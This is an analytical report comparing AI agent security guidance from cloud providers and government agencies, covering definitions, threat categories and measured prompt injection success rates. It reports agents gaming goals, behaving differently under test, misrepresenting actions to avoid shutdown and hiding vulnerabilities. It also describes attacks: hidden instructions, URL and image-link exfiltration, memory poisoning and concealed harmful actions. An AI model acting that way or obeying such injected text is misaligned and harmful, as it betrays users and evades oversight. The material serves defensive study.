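# Security principles for AI agents: what cloud providers and government bodies recommend

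## The documents compared and the concepts they share

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses and carries out actions through software tools. While a chatbot produces text for a person to act on, an agent can send the email, change the database record or place the order itself. This complicates the security question of who may do what on which system, because the program making the request now relies on a model whose output is partly unpredictable and whose input includes text from strangers.

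Since May 2025, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and several governments have published advice on securing AI agents. The documents differ a good deal in purpose and audience, but they rely on the same few concepts, some of which are much older than language models.

### One agent, one task

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to answer a supplier's question about the March invoice. The agent can call three software functions, known as tools: one reads the manager's mailbox, one searches the company's business records and one sends email. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) divides a typical agent's work into stages and attaches a security concern to each. The manager's request passes through the same stages.

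The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the text of the supplier's email. The model receives all of it as one input. Suppose the email also contains a line, in white type on a white background, asking for the full customer list to be attached to the reply. If the model acts on that line, a prompt injection has succeeded, meaning that instructions in the model's input have changed what it does. The injection is indirect because the instructions came from content the agent read, not from its user. Díaz and colleagues advise developers to mark off the trusted parts of a prompt from the untrusted parts. They also concede that current LLMs do not keep the parts rigorously separate, so the marking makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out.

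Other bodies describe the same weakness. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national agencies wrote together ("the joint guidance" below), gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) uses the term cross-prompt injection and explains that the malicious text can be in a program's on-screen elements as well as in a document.

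Next the model plans. It might look up the invoice, compare the amounts, draft an answer and send it, revising the plan after each result. Díaz and colleagues point out that each time through this loop, the model can reason badly or hostile data can take over the plan. Harm can also occur without an attacker. In their example, a user asks the agent to "email Mike about the project update", and it picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential material.

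A bad plan causes harm when the agent calls a tool. The principle of least privilege limits that harm by giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The invoice task requires one mailbox, one supplier's records and permission to send one reply. If the agent has no access to the customer list, the hidden line in the email achieves nothing, even if the model tries to follow it. Díaz and colleagues want to take the principle further than in ordinary software by adjusting an agent's permissions to the user's current request. For instance, an agent helping with creative writing should lose the ability to delete files during that task.

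An agent's access tends to grow over time. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because this is quick. The team later adds write access so that the agent can fix the problems it finds, and again grants more than the job needs. Access also grows as teams add connections. An agent connected to a mailbox, shared files, support tickets and source code can combine data from all four in ways that nobody approved as a whole, even though each connection may seem safe on its own. Microsoft presents these as common patterns but gives no figures for how often they occur.

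In the example, the agent is allowed to search the company's records but the supplier is not. If the supplier's email causes the agent to hand over what it finds, the supplier has in effect used the agent's access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with less access induces a trusted program to misuse its greater access. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* cites this problem as a reason to put particular effort into identity and authorisation, for machines as well as people.

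The joint guidance describes a larger case. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, checking those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

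Prompt injection and the confused deputy often occur together, but they are separate problems. In another scenario in the joint guidance, an insider openly asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider is not in the IT group that holds such privileges. Checking whether the insider may delete logs would stop the deletion, whereas a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find little to flag in the request.

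The agent handling the invoice may store a note for later use, such as that the supplier has changed its bank account. If the note came from a malicious email, it can do harm weeks later in an unrelated task, when nobody is thinking about the email. AWS calls this memory poisoning and warns in the scoping matrix that such false information can corrupt decisions across many interactions and users. Díaz and colleagues ask developers to keep each user's memory strictly separate and to let users see and control what the agent has stored.

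The last step, displaying the reply on the manager's screen, can leak data. An attacker can cause the model's answer to include a link to an image whose address contains confidential data. When the application displays the answer, it fetches the image, and the request carries the data to the attacker's server. To prevent this, the application has to follow an established web security practice and clean and check the model's output before showing it.

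Two kinds of protection can interrupt this sequence. The first, a deterministic control, is a rule that ordinary software enforces, with the same result for the same request whatever the model outputs. Díaz and colleagues describe a policy engine, software outside the model that intercepts each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to confirm it. In their example, it blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. It can also account for earlier events, such as whether the agent has just read data from a suspicious source.

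A model-based defence relies on an AI model's judgement. Developers can train the main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. They can also use a smaller model, called a classifier, to screen inputs and outputs for signs of manipulation. Another model can estimate whether a proposed plan is likely to end badly.

The invoice example shows why one sort of protection is rarely enough. A rule that blocks all outgoing email once the agent has read a message from outside the company would stop the customer list from being sent, but it would also block the answer the manager asked for, since that goes to the same supplier. Asking the manager to confirm each message solves this but interrupts the manager. A classifier might tell a two-line answer from a customer list without interrupting anyone, but a new kind of attack can fool it, and its failures are hard to predict. Google,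 AWS and Microsoft all use both sorts of protection, though they differ in how much they rely on each.

### Who wrote the documents, and for whom

Google's paper of May 2025, the earliest of the texts, is written for developers of agent products and offers questions for them to ask about their own designs. It proposes three principles: an agent should have well-defined human controllers, its powers should have limits, and people should be able to observe its actions and planning. The paper is an introduction and promises a fuller one with more technical detail.

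AWS has published two texts with different purposes. The scoping matrix, by Aaron Brown and Matt Saner, is meant to help organisations classify a system before they choose controls for it. Its four scopes range from an agent that can only look up free times in a calendar to one that books a meeting unprompted after another agent has summarised a video call. AWS News' *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), an entry on a site that collects AWS announcements, dates the post to 21 November 2025. This is consistent with Huang's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), which on 16 December described the matrix as recently launched.

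The second text is AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, by Mark Ryland, Riggs Goodman III and Todd MacDermid, dated 2 April 2026 in AWS's list of security posts. It summarises AWS's response to a US government inquiry and sets out four principles: secure development practices apply to every component of an agent system, traditional security controls remain fully applicable, enforcement should start with deterministic controls outside the model, and an agent should earn greater autonomy through continuing evaluation.

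Microsoft has spread its principles over several posts. The first, of 16 October 2025, sets four conditions for agents that use new Windows features. Agents run under their own accounts, start with limited privileges and carry a signature from a trusted source, and Windows supports them in collecting data only for clearly defined purposes. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) still refers to these principles. Because they cover only Windows, Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* is a better counterpart to the Google and AWS papers. It advises organisations that build agents from ready-made models and tools to give each agent a narrow job, start its permissions at zero, fix in code the points at which a person must review, and never let an agent share its user's identity. Microsoft's July 2026 post on least privilege explains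 how teams that run agents can put part of this advice into practice.

AWS was responding to the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, issued by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI issued the request on 8 January 2026, with replies due by 9 March, and addressed it mainly to security researchers and to developers and deployers of agents. The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

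CAISI issued its request for information to collect evidence, so nothing in it counts as a NIST recommendation. CAISI asked 24 lettered questions under five headings, including which controls could improve the security of agents and how mature those controls are, and endorsed no answer. The background section mentions least privilege, but only to report what some organisations have begun to do. CAISI said only that the replies may inform its later work, including technical guidelines.

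The replies also represent the commenters' views, not NIST's. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive replies, including those from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. They most often found commenters, Microsoft among them, saying that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. They also report that Microsoft and Anthropic both consider existing federal definitions of a security incident a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST staff have since published their own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, which also reports commenters' views.

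Two other US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), did make recommendations that spring, in the joint guidance. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026 with the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and labelled each part of their advice for the developers, vendors or operators who need it most. They are the most cautious of the bodies compared here, and recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. AWS, by contrast, judges in its four principles that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks in many domains.

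Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers more than security. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed it, and a minister launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to the digital ministry's release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework gives organisations technical and non-technical measures for deploying agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a law firm's note, lists four concerns: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to take responsibility. Inside Privacy reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had released a discussion paper closer to this report's subject, "Securing Agentic AI", a few months earlier.

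The companies have products to sell, which affects how their advice should be read. After listing its principles, AWS explains how its own service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, implements them, and Microsoft released its Windows principles with a preview of a Windows feature. The advice may still be right, and government agencies, which have nothing to sell, give the same advice on several points. But Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that a standard which adopts one architecture favours the firms whose products already match it. A company's preference for a particular design therefore needs support from other sources before it counts as a finding.

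| Document | Date | Main readers | Form and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's paper, by Díaz and colleagues | May 2025 | Developers of agent products | 17-page paper; three principles |
| Windows agent principles, Microsoft | 16 October 2025 | Windows users, businesses and developers | Short blog post; four principles |
| Scoping matrix, AWS | 21 November 2025 | Organisations deploying agents | Long blog post; four scopes, six areas of control |
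| Request for information, NIST | 8 January 2026 | Developers, deployers, security researchers | Four Federal Register pages; questions only |
| Model framework for agentic AI, IMDA (MDDI) | 22 January 2026 | Organisations deploying agents | Governance framework; four dimensions |
| Four principles, AWS | 2 April 2026 | Organisations building and running agents | Blog post; four principles |
| Joint guidance, Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partners | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | 28-page guide; five groups of risks, practices by lifecycle stage |
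| Defence in depth for agents, Microsoft | Not established | Organisations building agents | Blog post; four layers, four design patterns |
| Least privilege for agents, Microsoft | 16 July 2026 | Teams deploying agents | Blog post; four recommended practices |

This comparison includes the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) only as a co-author of the joint guidance. It does not examine any separate texts on agents from the NCSC, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) or France's cyber security agency (ANSSI), so the lack of a German or French row does not mean that those agencies have published nothing on agents.

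## How each body defines an AI agent

Cloud providers and government agencies define AI agents in similar ways, but their definitions differ on whether less typical systems count, such as one that can read data but not change it, or one that starts work with no user present. Depending on which definition it follows, a security team may apply the full set of agent controls to such a system or treat it as an ordinary application.

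IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) states that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, then lists features that agents usually share. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, took the same view in its reply to the NIST request. It called the lack of a settled definition healthy in some ways, because developers are still trying designs that differ in architecture and in the security controls that suit them. It still asked CAISI to develop shared terminology for agent security.

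### The definitions side by side

NIST defines an agent mainly by its parts. An AI agent system has at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software, which provides tools that give the model a range of actions to choose from. The system can plan, and its autonomous actions affect real-world systems or environments. AWS lists similar parts but requires the model to be an LLM. The LLM serves as a reasoning engine that plans and executes sequences of actions autonomously, at machine speed and with real-world consequences.

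Díaz and colleagues at Google define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and takes autonomous actions to achieve goals set by a user. Their examples include systems as simple as one that sorts incoming service requests into categories, as well as one that researches a topic across several sources and drafts an email about it. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), which is a news item from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and not a formal standard, uses almost the same wording but does not mention who sets the goals.

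The six agencies combine both approaches in the joint guidance. They define agentic systems as consisting of one or more agents that rely on an AI model, such as an LLM, to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. The systems also include tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies say these systems differ from earlier uses of LLMs because they accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, pursue goals and create long-term plans.

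IMDA describes agentic systems as ones that plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives. It adapted this from a draft by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), so the two agencies start from much the same definition. The draft is an addendum to CSA's guidelines on securing AI, and its official page, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), is dated 17 June 2026. IMDA's wording comes from version 1.0 of its framework. IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the new version draws on feedback from more than 60 organisations and keeps the same four-part structure. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adds that it includes case studies of organisations applying the framework.

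The table breaks five of the definitions into their elements. It has no column for Microsoft or for the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities, which Inside Global Tech lists among the regulators that have commented on agentic AI.

| Element | NIST | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Díaz and colleagues (Google) | AWS | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | At least one generative AI model | An AI model, such as an LLM | An "AI system"; no model type in the definition | An LLM | A language model of any size; other types acknowledged |
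| Tools | Required | Part of any LLM-based system | Interaction with other systems | Required | A core component |
| Planning | Capable of planning | Long-term plans | From simple automation to multi-step plans | Sequences of actions | Plans over multiple steps |
| Autonomy | Discretionary, autonomous actions | No continuous human intervention | Autonomous actions | Autonomous, at machine speed | Some degree of independence |
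| Effect on the world | Affects real-world systems; the request's scope adds lasting changes outside the system | Takes action "where applicable" | Acts, where an LLM mainly generates content | Real-world consequences | Takes actions, which include web searches |
| Source of the goal | Not stated | User directions; designers also define goals | The user | Not stated | The user |

### How agentic AI differs from generative AI

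Generative AI produces text, images or other content for people to use, and the six agencies describe agentic AI as building on it by connecting the model to other software. AWS says a person can reject a chatbot's output, but an agent can complete an unintended action before anyone has time to step in. Anthropic says a manipulated agent takes a bad action instead of producing a bad answer as a manipulated chatbot would.

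The difference between generative AI and an agent lies in the software around the model, so the same model can be used in both. An LLM that drafts an email in a chat window is generative AI. If a developer adds a tool that sends email and lets the model decide when to use it, the product has the main elements of all five definitions. A small product update can therefore turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model, and security reviewers who check only for model changes would miss it.

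Most of the definitions use the word "autonomous" without saying how much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent. The six agencies write that agentic systems operate without continuous human intervention, but also that agents can act without requiring any human intervention. Read strictly, the second description would exclude an agent that must wait for a person's approval. The joint guidance recommends prior approval for high-impact actions, so the first description must be closer to what the agencies mean. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), the discussion paper by Singapore's cyber agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the milder "semi-autonomously", and AWS's scoping matrix includes systems that need approval before every action. Adding an approval step makes an agent safer, but the system still counts as an agent.

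IMDA's definition is more precise because it separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which the other definitions combine. The action-space is the range of actions the agent has permission to take, which depends mainly on its tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide when and how to act towards a goal. An agent with powerful tools may have little autonomy if its instructions are a detailed operating procedure, while an agent told to use its own judgement may be able to do very little if its only tool runs code in a sealed test environment. IMDA says that "computer use" agents, which operate a computer and browser as a person would, have an especially wide action-space because they are not limited to tools that a developer has defined.

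Of the five definitions, only the six agencies' definition mentions underspecified objectives. Their example of a goal, "minimise downtime for this server", leaves the agent to decide how. They warn elsewhere that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Not having to spell out the steps is a reason to use an agent, but it also creates a risk that the agent will take harmful steps nobody has ruled out.

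### A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents

Four cases show which systems the definitions cover. NIST explicitly classifies the first, and AWS and the six agencies address parts of the third. The other classifications are inferences from the definitions' wording.

The first is a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy. Ordinary software finds matching passages in the policy documents and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes an answer. NIST excludes such systems from its request, provided they "are not orchestrated to act autonomously". The chatbot also appears to fall outside the other definitions, because the model chooses no actions and a person reads what it writes.

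The proviso in NIST's exclusion matters once developers let the model decide what to search for, read the results and search again. The model is then planning and using a tool. IMDA gives searching the web as an example of an agent's action, so this version of the chatbot is probably an agent under Singapore's definition. It is less clear whether NIST's request covers it, since a search normally changes nothing.

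The image-link attack described earlier needs no agent tools, so it could also leak data from a chatbot that is not an agent, if the chatbot's application loads images from any address.

### A read-only summariser that can fetch web addresses

The second system summarises a manager's new email each morning. It cannot send, delete or edit anything, but it can open links to summarise the linked pages. An attacker sends the manager an email with hidden instructions to find the latest message about a merger and open a certain web address with the text of that message added to the end. When the summariser requests the page, the attacker's server receives the full address, including the confidential text. Sensitive data disclosure is one of the two main risks that Díaz and colleagues name, and their description of it includes this method of sending stolen data in a web address.

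NIST's definition probably covers the summariser, which has a generative model, tools and some choice about which links to open. CAISI limited its request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. Read literally, that limit may exclude the summariser, because only fetching pages makes no such change.

CAISI may not have meant this. The attacker's server will normally record the visit, which is a lasting change on somebody else's machine, and opening a link can also confirm a subscription or cancel a booking. Other parts of the request also fit a wider reading better. CAISI lists threats to confidentiality among the risks of agents, and it asks about network access permissions and how agents interact with web services. But it does not say how to classify a read-only system with internet access.

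If CAISI reused the wording in technical guidelines, that gap would let a team label its summariser "read-only", conclude that the guidelines did not apply, and leave the program with access to both confidential mail and the open internet.

The other bodies' texts make that mistake less likely. IMDA asks which systems an agent's tools can reach, and separately whether the agent can write to them or only read. The summariser can only read, but it reaches external systems. Díaz and colleagues want developers to record whether each action is read-only or changes something, and whether it handles sensitive data. AWS wants a human decision for operations such as communicating sensitive information externally, so a leak presumably counts as one of the "real-world consequences" in its definition.

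The joint guidance is harder to apply. Summarising an inbox is a well-specified task that needs no long-term plan, so the summariser lacks two of the four features that the agencies consider distinctive. The agencies do not seem to require all four, however, because their examples of agents with overly broad permissions include a calendar bot and an email assistant. They also say that a person should review or approve actions such as system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic that leaves the organisation's network). For the summariser, this means that a person would check before it opens an outside address, which is when the data would escape.

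A read-only agent can do harm even without internet access. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with no access to the human resources system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it is allowed to read, and nobody has attacked it. If the agent could only read, it would change nothing in the company's records, so a definition based on lasting changes would exclude it.

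### A patching agent with no user present

A software vendor releases a security update at night, and an automatic alert starts an agent on a company's network. While the administrators are asleep, the agent reads the release notes, decides which servers to update first, installs the update and restarts the machines.

This system's model, tools and effects meet every definition. Installing software is a persistent change. NIST notes that organisations can deploy agents with little or no human oversight, and AWS mentions fully autonomous systems that start their own activities in response to external events. The six agencies call the conditions that prompt an agent to act "triggers" and treat setting them as part of system design.

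The goal is harder to identify, because Google and IMDA both write of user-defined goals and no user asked for this particular update. Díaz and colleagues clearly expect such cases, since they tell developers to ask whether an agent acts when the user may not be there to supervise it. The most natural reading is that the user is the administrator who deployed the agent, and the goal is the standing instruction to keep the servers up to date.

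That reading makes it harder to follow Google's advice to adjust permissions to the user's current request, because no user makes a request at night. The developer can base permissions on the agent's general purpose instead, but that gives the agent access to every server it might ever need to patch. The developer can also use the alert to decide which servers the agent may touch, but then the system has to verify the alert, since anyone able to forge one could choose the target. Google also requires every agent to have well-defined human controllers, so the company has to name people responsible for this agent even though nobody talks to it.

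### A fixed script with no model

The last system is a script that copies a database to a backup server every night. It follows the same steps each time and contains no AI model, so all five definitions exclude it. IMDA comes closest to including the script, because it notes that software agents are not new and that some make decisions by deterministic rules, but it limits its framework to agents built on language models.

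The script may have the same administrator access as the patching agent and could do as much damage. But an attacker would have to alter the script or exploit a flaw in it, whereas the agent might follow an instruction hidden in the release notes. For a similar reason, NIST asked for comments on the novel risks of machine learning models inside agent systems, but not on the risks that agents share with other software.

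Adding a single call to a model makes a script harder to classify. Suppose a script sends each customer request to an LLM, which assigns it one of five categories, and then files the request in the matching folder. This matches Google's example of simple automation. It fits NIST's "range of discretionary actions" less well, since the model has only five options and doesn't control what happens next, and it involves none of the long-term planning in the joint guidance. If the script rejects any answer outside the five categories, a hidden instruction can at worst send a request to the wrong folder. How much protection the system needs then depends on the harm a misfiled request could do. Misfiling a question about opening hours does little harm, but a fraud report filed as general feedback may go unread for weeks.

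## The threats each body names and how often test attacks succeed

The bodies compared here categorize threats differently, and not all of them treat both attacks and model errors as security problems. For example, a customer's fraud report can land in the wrong folder because an attacker hid an instruction in it or because the model misread it, and the customer suffers the same harm either way. Researchers have measured how often attacks succeed for one threat, indirect prompt injection. The rates range from 0.2% to 100%, depending on the model, the attacker and the counting method.

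### Four ways to sort the threats

Díaz and colleagues at Google name two threats, which they define by outcome. A rogue action is an action that is unintended, harmful or against policy, and sensitive data disclosure is the unauthorised release of private information. Each can have several causes. For example, an attacker can cause a rogue action through prompt injection, but an agent can also misunderstand the buttons on a complicated website and buy something by accident. Díaz and colleagues add that a rogue action can do more damage when the agent has more permissions, and that damage from a leak is often irreversible.

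The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies sort threats by where the weakness lies, which gives them five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when somebody steals its credentials.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as checking permissions when the system starts and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, with or without an attacker's help.
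- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise because people may be unable to find out which component did what, and why.

The five groups overlap, so two teams sorting the same incidents could easily arrive at different totals. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company connects a third-party scheduling tool to an agent that handles support tickets, without reviewing the tool's privileges. An attacker compromises the tool, uses permissions the agent obtained at start-up to reach customers' accounts, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies classify this as a design and configuration risk, but excess privilege and the links between agents contribute as much to the harm.

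NIST's list is narrower because CAISI set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication. It names three kinds of risk. The first is adversarial data, which an attacker can put in the training material (data poisoning) or feed to the model during use, as in indirect prompt injection. The second is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model. The third is harm from models that nobody has compromised.

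AWS gives most space to the flaws that CAISI set aside. It lists privilege escalation, confused deputy problems, session hijacking (taking over somebody's logged-in session), code injection and supply chain risks, and argues that some of them get worse with agents. Agents work faster and on a larger scale than people, so excess privileges can do more harm. An agent's supply chain includes models, plugins, tool servers and data sources as well as ordinary code.

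The table matches the lists to ten threats. It uses Google's account of its two risks, the agencies' five groups, the background section of the NIST request and AWS's four principles.

| Threat | Díaz and colleagues (Google) | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | NIST | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in content the agent reads | A cause of both risks | Behaviour | Adversarial data | A reason for controls outside the model |
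| Corrupted training data | No mention | Behaviour | Adversarial data | No mention |
| Backdoor in a model | No mention | Closest match: model manipulation, under structural | A category of its own | Closest match: models as part of the supply chain |
| Uncompromised agent misreads or bends its task | Rogue actions | Behaviour | Harm from uncompromised models | Unintended actions, but no separate category |
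| Deceptive behaviour | No mention | Behaviour | No mention; may fit "misaligned objectives" | No mention |
| Excess access, confused deputy | Makes rogue actions worse | Privilege | Outside the three categories | Carries over from other software |
| Stolen or forged identity | A general challenge, not a listed risk | Privilege | Authentication flaws set aside | Session hijacking |
| Compromised third-party tool | Deceptive descriptions, insecure tools | Design and configuration; structural | Outside, unless it attacks the model | Supply chain |
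| Overload, or failures that spread between agents | No category | Structural | Availability, if a model's behaviour causes it | No mention |
| Actions nobody can trace | A matter for controls | Accountability | Questions on monitoring only | A matter for controls |

The joint guidance has the fewest gaps. NIST and AWS each omit much of what the other includes, so a company that used either text alone as a checklist would miss many of the threats. However, CAISI refers readers to other NIST publications for general security controls.

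Google's two outcomes barely cover availability, meaning whether the system keeps working. An attacker can give an agent input that makes it use so much computing power or make so many paid requests that it stops serving anyone. Díaz and colleagues mention system disruption as a possible result of a rogue action, but an overloaded agent may have taken no forbidden action. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers availability directly because it uses the traditional division of security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The paper is a lightly edited version of the reply to CAISI from Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users. Under availability, it describes one failed component causing others to stall or retry endlessly, which adds to the load on shared systems.

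Li and colleagues also pay more attention than the other bodies to who the attackers might be. They list people who write content the agent will read, suppliers of the agent's components, attackers on the network, insiders, and anyone with access to the user's device. The list is useful because these people have very different powers. Someone who posts a product review can only put text in front of the agent, while the supplier of a plugin may have code running with the agent's privileges.

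### When an agent misbehaves and nobody attacked it

The lists differ most on agents that cause harm without an attacker. CAISI explicitly includes them when the model's behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its example is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. The agencies' uptime agent does this when it disables security updates.

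The six agencies go further and include deception. They write that agents may change their behaviour when a test appears to be under way, misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability they have found and should report. They name no system or experiment in this passage, so readers can't tell from it how common such behaviour is. If it does happen, an agent could behave better in tests than in actual use, which would weaken any policy of granting more autonomy based on a good record.

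Díaz and colleagues at Google say that rogue actions can stem from "fundamental misalignment or misinterpretation". By alignment they mean that an agent's actions reasonably match what the user intended. Their examples are all misunderstandings, such as an email sent to the wrong Mike or an accidental purchase. They give no example of an agent that understands the request and pursues something else, so it is unclear whether their category is as broad as NIST's third, as their wording suggests.

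AWS describes the problem without making it a category of threat. In the published summary of its reply to CAISI, it warns that unintended actions happen fast and that agents may miss ambiguities a person would notice or fail to grasp unwritten limits. It also advises watching for "behavioral drift", a change in how an agent acts after an update to its model, prompts or tools. The summary does not mention misaligned goals or deception. This omission may matter less for AWS than it would for a body that relied on detecting attacks, because a rule that blocks a payment works the same way whether an attacker or a misunderstanding prompted the payment.

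Li and colleagues say that all three security properties can be violated without a malicious adversary, and some of the causes do not involve the model. A recovery mechanism may repeat an action that has already gone through, or an agent may store an incorrect fact in memory and rely on it later.

There is a reasonable case for treating mistakes and attacks separately, because only attackers adapt to safeguards. A safeguard that catches 99% of an agent's ordinary errors may be very good, but one that stops 99% of attacks may be close to useless, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. A security team that had to investigate every wrong answer would also have less time to deal with intruders.

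That argument works better for testing than for dealing with incidents. When records have vanished from a database, investigators may not know at first whether someone attacked the agent. The six agencies point out that an agent can respond differently to identical prompts, and that fragmented logs can hide how several agents reached a decision. If only attacks counted as security incidents, investigators would need to know that an attack had occurred before they could decide whether to open a case. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft and Anthropic have complained about a version of this problem in federal incident definitions. NIST and the six agencies have the more practical position on incidents.

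### CAISI's hijacking tests of January 2025

Almost all the published measurements of attack success are about indirect prompt injection, which is only one row of the table. They don't measure how often an agent games its instructions or deceives its operators, or how often one agent's error spreads to others.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, explains why later figures vary so much, though its own numbers are now mainly of historical interest. CAISI uses the term agent hijacking for indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions. It tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters a malicious instruction while doing an ordinary task.

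The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model, developing them on one group of office tasks and testing them on another. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. They also worked in AgentDojo's simulated travel, messaging and banking settings, which they were not designed for. This version of the model had resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, so a buyer who looked only at the standard test would have overestimated its safety.

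CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and the average weighted the harmless email and the ransom equally. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. A model's output varies between attempts, so an attacker who can easily retry has a better chance of success than the single-attempt rate.

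### The public competition

The company Gray Swan has since run large red-teaming contests, in which members of the public try to make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest to attack 13 models from 2025. CAISI helped design the analysis. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

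In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it made the agent carry out a specific harmful action and left no sign of this in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent. A successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. Google would call this a rogue action. In the agencies' terms, it is a behaviour risk that creates an accountability risk, because the summary gives the user no reason to look further.

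The concealment rule lowers the headline rates. When attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, the attempt passed the further checks only about 53% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 24%. Agents therefore presumably took the harmful action, hidden or not, more often than the published rates show, perhaps several times more often for the strongest model. The organisers also divided successes by all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging.

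Attackers in the contest also had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation before the attack and knowing exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

That description seems too strong given a later test. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and ran it on a replica of the contest against its own GPT-5.1 model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. These are percentages of scenarios, not attempts, so they can't be compared with the 0.5% and 8.5%. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its new tool works. Even so, the gap suggests that the contest results reflected the participants' skill as well as the models' weakness.

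Attacks on agents that call tools succeeded in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a screen, and Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable when operating a screen than when calling tools.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between scores on a hard science test and resistance to attack. The developer mattered more, which suggests that training choices explain much of the difference. The team re-ran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and they succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on less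 resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones.

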